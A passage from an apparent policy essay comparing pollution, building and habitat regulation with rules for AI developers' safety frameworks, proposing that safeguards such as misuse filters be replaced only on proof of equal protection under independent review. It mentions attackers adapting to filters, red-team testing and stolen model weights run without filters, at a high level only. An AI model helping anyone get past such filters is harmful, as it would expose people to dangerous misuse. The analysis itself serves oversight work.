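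If a ten-year plan fails, Natural England has two months to publish its final report. The minister then has six months to say what the government will do about it, and two more years to report whether that worked. The public might wait almost 13 years from the start of the plan to learn whether anyone had repaired the damage. The minister need only take the steps they consider proportionate, taking the cost into account.

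### Why the cap did better

| | How soon and how directly people could measure the result | Who judged it | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Continuously, as tons of gas; the link to health and ecosystems was less certain | A federal agency, using instruments on each plant | Later cuts reduced pollution, but lakes and forests recovered slowly and nobody could reverse deaths |
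| Leaky buildings | Years later, once rot showed | Councils or private certifiers, before anyone could see the result | Mostly, at great expense |
| Replacement habitats | Area quickly; ecological quality over years | Regulators, who often enforced permits weakly | Sometimes; wetlands recovered better than many other habitats |
| England's delivery plans | At the middle and end of plans lasting up to ten years | A minister, relying on the agency that does the work | Depends on the feature; the Act requires only proportionate repairs |

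The sulphur dioxide cap had the fastest measurements and the judge with the least discretion, but four cases are too few to show how much either condition contributed to its success. The cap also had an automatic fine and coincided with cheap coal. New Zealand might have had fewer leaky houses with stricter inspectors, even if the rot had still taken years to appear.

The tall stacks are a somewhat useful comparison because they involved the same industry and the same gas. Officials could measure the air near a plant, and utilities met the standard, but the pollution moved to where the standard did not apply. Quick measurement is therefore not enough if the measurement leaves out part of the harm. Florida's wetland programme had the same weakness, since its records covered only the losses the law regulated.

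Reliable measurement also made it safer to let companies choose their methods. A utility that switched coal did not have to persuade anyone that the new coal was as good as a scrubber, because the instruments would show within days if it wasn't. The New Zealand builder could offer only a prediction, which the council had to accept or reject. When a regulator must rely on predictions, it matters much more who makes them and what happens to that person if the predictions are wrong.

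A wrong prediction does more harm when its results can't be reversed. A plant that emitted too much one year could emit less the next. The owners of a rotten house could rebuild it if they had the money. But a developer who destroys an old forest in exchange for planting young trees can't restore the forest if those trees die.

### How far the comparisons hold for AI

Everyday misuse of AI models is like sulphur dioxide emissions in that some of it can be measured quickly, by counting the requests a developer's filter blocks. But the developer has no equivalent of the smokestack instrument to measure the misuse that gets past the filter. Attackers also adapt to the filter, a problem that does not arise when measuring sulphur dioxide.

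Trading and fines also suited a harm that came in many small, similar units. Each extra ton did roughly as much damage as the last, so it made sense to charge $2,000 for it and let another plant make up the difference. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, no other company can make up for it by blocking more requests. A cap could still work for lesser harms, such as fraud, if someone outside the company could count them.

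Catastrophic AI risk looks more like the case of the leaky buildings. A safeguard can seem sound for years because nobody capable has tried to get past it, and meanwhile other companies copy the design. But thousands of houses leaked, and each failure harmed a limited number of people, so the country could recognise the pattern and change its code before building the next generation of houses. The first AI catastrophe could do more harm than a better rule would prevent afterwards.

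Developers can get some evidence of how well a filter works before release by having testers attack it. This gives them an advantage over New Zealand's builders, who cannot reproduce the effects of ten years of weather in a week of testing.

The wetland programmes are the closest parallel to safety benchmarks. Regulators counted hectares because they are easy to count, and a developer's score on a fixed set of attacks is attractive for the same reason. The Australian forest policies resemble the clauses in AI frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. In both cases, the party that wants permission argues that much of the harm would have happened anyway. The forest policies tended to overestimate how much harm that was, and an AI company has the same incentive to overestimate how many people would turn to its rival.

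Replacing wetlands with larger ones left some margin for error, and a regulator could similarly require a new AI safeguard to do better than the old one. But filters can share weaknesses, so doubling their number does not double the protection, whereas doubling a wetland's area might double its bird population.

England's law is the closest match to AI companies' frameworks in who judges a change, because ministers assessed their own bill much as a company's leaders approve changes to their own framework. However, a public watchdog published its disagreement while Parliament could still change the bill, and the government strengthened the test within three months. None of the frameworks or laws compared earlier requires an outside body to give such an opinion before a developer's revised framework takes effect. A watchdog for AI would also need access to private test results, whereas anyone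 could read the bill.

Replacing an AI safeguard is in one respect easier to undo than any of these changes, because a developer can switch the old filter back on in minutes, while a new wetland takes years to grow. But the old filter can stop only future attacks. People who have already obtained dangerous instructions still have them, and anyone who has stolen the model's weights can run it without a filter.

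## Can one rule combine a fixed level with fixed measures?

American smog law has combined a fixed level with fixed measures since 1990. In that year's amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress fixed both the result and many of the methods for ozone, a main component of smog. For sulphur dioxide from power plants, it set a cap and let the utilities choose how to meet it.

### What the Clean Air Act fixes

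Under the 1970 version of the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on ozone and other pollutants, and each state wrote a plan to meet them by methods of its choice. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that a state could exempt individual polluters as long as its plan would still meet the limits. The D.C. Circuit's *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) recounts how little this approach did to reduce ozone. Congress postponed the deadline from the mid-1970s to the end of 1987, but between August 1987 and February 1989 the number of areas over the ozone limit rose from 70 to 90. The hot summer of 1988 probably explains part of that rise, because heat speeds up the reactions that form ozone. But after nearly two decades and repeated missed deadlines, Congress stopped relying on the limits alone.

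The 1990 amendments sorted areas that broke the ozone limit into five classes, from Marginal to Extreme. More polluted areas got more time to meet the limit but had to adopt stricter controls. An area that missed its deadline moved up a class and had to adopt stricter controls, even if its air had improved.

Three sections of the Act restrict later changes:

- Under section 110(l), EPA may not approve a change to a state's plan that would interfere with meeting the limits.
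- Section 193, which appears in the U.S. Code's *General savings clause* (2013), protects controls from before the amendments in areas that break a limit. A state may change one only if the change "insures equivalent or greater emission reductions" of the same pollutant.
- Section 172(e), in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, applies if EPA relaxes a limit. Areas that have not met the limit must still have controls "not less stringent" than those required before.

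A state that wants to replace an old control in a polluted area therefore has to match what that control achieved and stay on course to meet the limit. EPA had approved changes to the air quality plan for Clark County, Nevada, because they did not relax it. Judge Paez (2001), in *Robert W. Hall, Petitioner, v. United States Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent*, rejected that test for an area whose existing rules had not produced clean air. An AI developer's promise not to get worse is likewise not enough if the developer's starting level of protection was poor.

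### What the courts decided

In 1997 EPA replaced its ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour, with a limit of 0.08 averaged over eight hours. It estimated that 0.09 over eight hours would have given about the same protection as the old limit, so the new limit was also stricter. Under EPA's 2004 rule, 76 of the 122 areas that broke the new limit would have followed the older, more flexible approach. The D.C. Circuit ruled that any area above 0.09 on the new scale had air at least as bad as Congress had in mind in 1990, and so had to follow the mandatory controls even though EPA had changed how it measured ozone.

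AI developers change their measurements too. Suppose a filter lets through 4% of attacks in last year's test but 1% in this year's easier one. A new filter that lets through 3% in this year's test looks better than the old one if its result is compared with last year's 4%, but it lets through three times as many attacks as the old filter does in the same test. The developer has to run the old filter on the new test before comparing the two filters.

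The 2006 case also depended on the meaning of "controls". EPA accepted that areas should keep their old controls after it had tightened the limit, but it left several requirements out of the definition. Under that definition, states could drop the older, stricter permit rules for new factories, the fees on major polluters in the worst areas that missed their deadlines, and the back-up plans for areas that fell behind. The court held that these were controls too, and D.C. Circuit (2007) found no merit in challenges to its reading of the law. In a later ozone case, the court quoted its 2006 statement that Congress wanted air quality "improved until safe and never allowed to retreat thereafter".

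In 2011, in *NRDC v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit threw out EPA guidance on alternatives to the fees because EPA had issued it without public notice and comment, and because one of the alternatives conflicted with the Act. The court did not decide whether an equally strict programme could replace the fees. In 2018, in *S. Coast Air Quality Mgmt. Dist. v. Envtl. Prot. Agency*, it rejected a shortcut that let areas drop old controls without meeting all the Act's conditions for doing so. States can therefore replace some old controls, but EPA cannot create an easier way to prove that an area no longer needs them.

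This strictness means that EPA might have to wait for Congress to act before switching to a more efficient method. EPA had argued in 2006 that scientists understood ozone much better than they had in 1990. The judges replied that Congress had provided for regular reviews of the limits, but had not let EPA remove required controls whenever it found a more efficient method.

### A combined rule for a developer

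Coglianese distinguishes rules that prescribe means, results or management processes. He and the political scientist David Lazer argued in a 2003 article that prescribing means works best when firms are alike and the regulator knows what works, while prescribing results suits cases where the regulator can measure them. When firms differ and results are hard to measure, the regulator can require each firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and keep records.

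A safety framework contains commitments that fit each of these descriptions, so the same rule should not govern all of them:

| Commitment | Example | What the rule should fix |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard whose performance testers can measure | A filter against weapons requests | Its performance against each risk |
| A safeguard whose effect is hard to measure | Limits on which staff can reach the model's weights | The safeguard, until there is good evidence for a change |
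| A measure that produces evidence | Outside review, staff reporting channels, publication | The measure, including its independence from the company |

A combined rule might then read as follows:

1. Every safeguard on a dated list stays in place by default. The developer may add others at any time.
2. The developer may replace a safeguard if it shows that the new one protects at least as well. If the evidence is inconclusive, the old one stays.
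3. The baseline is the protection recorded when the developer made the promise, or any better level that it has proved since.
4. A gain against one kind of catastrophe cannot make up for a loss against another.
5. The developer may remove a safeguard without replacing it if it shows that the safeguard is useless or harmful.
6. Outside review, reporting channels and publication stay even if the developer's own tests show good results. Their form may change if outsiders keep at least as much access and independence.
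7. If protection falls below the baseline although the safeguards have not changed, the developer carries out back-up measures that it named in advance.
8. An independent reviewer decides whether the developer has met these conditions.

A new filter would have to pass a separate non-inferiority test against the baseline for every risk.

The ban on offsetting one risk against another and the back-up measures both have parallels in the Clean Air Act. A large new factory in a polluted area must offset its emissions with cuts in the same pollutant, normally in the same area, so a cut in sulphur dioxide cannot make up for more lead. Plans for polluted areas must also contain measures that take effect without further action by the state or EPA if the area falls behind schedule in cleaning up its air. A back-up measure for AI would deal with a filter that keeps running while attackers learn to defeat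 it. For example, the developer might promise to refuse all detailed questions about dangerous pathogens until it has brought the leak rate back down.

The condition for removing a safeguard is harder to write. The developer can compare the system with and without the safeguard if testers can measure its effect, but if they can't, requiring proof that it does nothing could keep it in place forever. Forced password changes locked out some thieves, so a company could not have shown that the changes were useless. But it could have argued that they led people to choose weaker passwords and so made accounts less safe overall. The reviewer should accept such an argument as long as the benefit and the harm concern the same risk, in this case someone taking over an account.

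### Protecting the sources of evidence

An outcome-level rule depends on the quality of the evidence about outcomes. If a company can replace its outside reviewers with an internal team, that team may decide whether the replacement was equivalent. Suppose outside reviewers find six serious flaws a year and publish all of them, while an internal team would find eight and publish three. The company might fix more flaws with the internal team, but outsiders would know about fewer of them and have a harder time checking the company's next claim.

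The Clean Air Act treats evidence similarly. Each plan for a polluted area must include a "comprehensive, accurate, current inventory" of emissions, but EPA may let a state compile it by another method unless EPA finds that method less effective overall.

Staff reports also provide evidence that tests miss, such as a manager's decision to switch off a filter for an important customer. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and can pick an executive who does not answer to the officer responsible for the policy. The company also promises that its contracts will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

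Nobody could set a performance figure for such a channel, because a year without reports could mean either that nobody broke the rules or that staff were afraid to say so. A company that closed the channel could therefore cite the lack of reports as evidence that nobody needed it. Keeping the channel as a named measure avoids that argument and is a small burden even if the channel turns out to be unnecessary.

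Publication also affects decisions before anyone outside the company reads the report. For example, Anthropic staff had to think about how they would justify a change in the next safeguards report. Karnofsky doesn't say how many risky changes this prevented, but the effect is plausible, and it depends on the company continuing to publish.

### Parts of the rule that exist already

Zhu found that when developers explain revisions to their commitments, they often leave out the changes that weaken them. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. Under California's act and the EU Code, a company can explain a revision with a general statement, such as that its requirements are now more flexible, without identifying which promises it loosened.

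Zhu traced Anthropic's small revision of April 2026 and found that five of the policy's commitments had changed materially. The marked-up copy showed all five changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two unclear or unmentioned. But a marked-up copy does not separate important edits from trivial ones or indicate whether a commitment became stronger or weaker, so Zhu warns that a company could comply in form without flagging the important changes.

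The list would also protect the baseline, because an auditor who checks a company only against its current framework will accept every unnoticed weakening as the new baseline. Companies have to keep their old versions public for the same reason. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog that covers four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders could not check the changelog.

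Anthropic's policy also provides for limited independent review. Since version 3.2, which took effect in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. GovAI criticised these conditions as too narrow before the trust gained this power.

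In a full review, the reviewers receive the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims and their view of what Anthropic left out of the public version. Because each Risk Report must explain how changes in safeguards affect overall risk, the reviewers can dispute a claim that a new safeguard is as good as the old one.

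The reviewers cannot block the change, however. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate, and the reviewers normally receive the report after they have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before its board and the trust consider the report. Under the combined rule, the old safeguard would stay in place until the reviewer agreed to its replacement.

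### Three proposals

In a test with 2,020 attacks of each kind, a developer's current filter let through 81 biological and 81 chemical attacks, or about 4% of each. The developer wants to replace it with one that lets through fewer attacks overall: 20 biological (about 1%) and 101 chemical (5%). The margin is 2 percentage points for each risk.

The new filter is clearly better against biological attacks. Against chemical attacks it does about 1 point worse, and the upper end of the confidence interval is about 2.3 points, so the reviewer rejects it. The developer retrains the filter until it lets through 81 chemical attacks again. The upper end of the interval is now about 1.2 points, and the reviewer approves the filter, provided it has done no worse against biological attacks.

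The baseline for biological attacks then falls from 4% to 1%, because the developer has proved that it can do better. The reviewer should also reduce the 2-point margin, because otherwise the next filter could let through almost three times as many biological attacks.

**Automated tests instead of outside testers.** Last year outside testers found 12 serious flaws in the developer's filters. The developer's own automated attacker found 40, including 11 of those 12. The developer proposes to end the outside testers' contract. These numbers are plausible, because Anthropic's automated system outperformed people in a similar way.

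The reviewer refuses the proposal, though the company would have a strong case if finding flaws were the only purpose. The proposal would leave outsiders without any test of their own, and the company would choose when to run its tool, which results counted as serious and what to publish. The missed flaw is another reason for caution, because without the outside testers the company might not have known that its tool had a blind spot.

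The reviewer could accept a different proposal, in which the outsiders run the automated attacker themselves, spend fewer hours on manual attacks and keep the right to publish. If the reviewer's organisation holds the testing contract, somebody else should decide, because approving the change would reduce that organisation's income.

**An obsolete evaluation.** The developer gives each new model a written exam on laboratory methods to find out whether it knows as much as experts. The last four models scored between 97% and 98%, well above the experts. The developer wants to drop the exam.

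The reviewer agrees, because nobody would learn anything new from another score of 97%. The developer must publish the final results and keep the safeguards it adopted when models first passed. It should also introduce a harder test of the same ability and give both tests to its current model, so that readers can relate the new scores to the old ones. Under this rule, Anthropic could have replaced its placeholder tests of autonomy in 2024 once a reviewer agreed that the new ones were better.

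By contrast, a test that no model has ever passed may be working perfectly, like a smoke alarm that has never gone off. To retire it, the developer would have to show that it would miss the dangerous ability, for instance by showing that a model known to have a harmless equivalent of that ability still fails the test.

### Objections to the rule

The rule means that changing a measure requires a lot of testing. Comparing two filters against three kinds of attack, with 2,020 attacks of each kind on each filter, takes 12,120 attacks. If a skilled person needs half an hour for each, that is about three years of full-time work. Better filters require even more testing. For filters that let through 1% of attacks, a margin of half a point requires about 8,300 attacks on each filter for every risk. A developer might keep a mediocre filter because it lacks the resources to prove that another is better.

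Automated attackers should reduce this cost considerably, although they may miss flaws that people would find. The developer could make small adjustments based on its own analysis, as in nuclear emergency planning, but once a year it would test their combined effect against the recorded baseline to keep small losses of protection from adding up.

A rule like this can also penalise those who adopt measures voluntarily. In the 1970s EPA wanted states to review new developments that would attract a lot of traffic, such as shopping centres. The federally imposed reviews were suspended, but states that had set up their own could abolish them only by showing that their air would still meet the limits (Environmental Law Reporter, 1980). Congress had to change the law in 1977 to correct this. An AI developer that expects similar treatment may avoid trying new safeguards, or may keep them off its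 list. To reduce this risk, the rule could allow a trial period of perhaps a year before a new safeguard is added to the list.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for security measures, because a detailed public list would help thieves. The developer could give the full list to the reviewer and publish only the purpose of each safeguard and the date and direction of every change. It could also publish a hash of the full list, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. Zhu recorded hashes of every framework in the study for a similar purpose. An inspector could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the list, but the public would still have to trust the reviewer's judgement of what was on it. The reviewer would also become another target for spies.

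The choice of reviewer therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers with family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. It also gives an example of an unsuitable reviewer, a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers might still be acceptable under that wording, even though it would have a strong financial reason not to offend them. AI safety is also a small field, in which reviewers and developers often know one another and may hope to work for one another later.

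A regulator could assign reviewers from an approved pool and pay them from a fee on all developers, so that no developer could dismiss a reviewer who rejected its proposals. So far, few organisations could join such a pool. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could encourage new ones by committing to work with them.

An independent reviewer may also be too cautious, because it will be blamed if it approves a bad replacement, but few people will notice if it rejects a good one. It should therefore have to give reasons and meet a deadline, and the developer should be able to appeal. The deadline matters because disputes over equivalence can last for years. The mine operators waited more than seven years for a final answer on their surveying instruments, and nine years after EPA tightened the ozone limit, the courts were still deciding which controls had to stay.

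In an emergency, even a week is too long to wait. Most urgent responses add protection, such as blocking a whole subject or taking a model offline, and the rule allows those without approval. The difficult case is a safeguard that has become dangerous, such as monitoring software that an intruder is using to read users' conversations. The developer should be able to switch it off at once, provided it restricts the model to make up for the lost protection and tells the reviewer within a day. If the reviewer has not approved a permanent change within 30 days, the restrictions stay until the developer has repaired the old safeguard or proved that a new one is as good. Anthropic's exemption for temporary changes has no time limit.

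A company can escape all of these conditions if it is free to delete the rule. EPA could not delete the ozone controls, because Congress had written them into law. Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the company's policy, but it does not need the trust's consent. A developer that wanted its promise to last could require such consent, and several months' public notice, for any change that loosened the rule itself. A law could make the notice compulsory, whereas California's act lets developers publish a change up to 30 days after making it.
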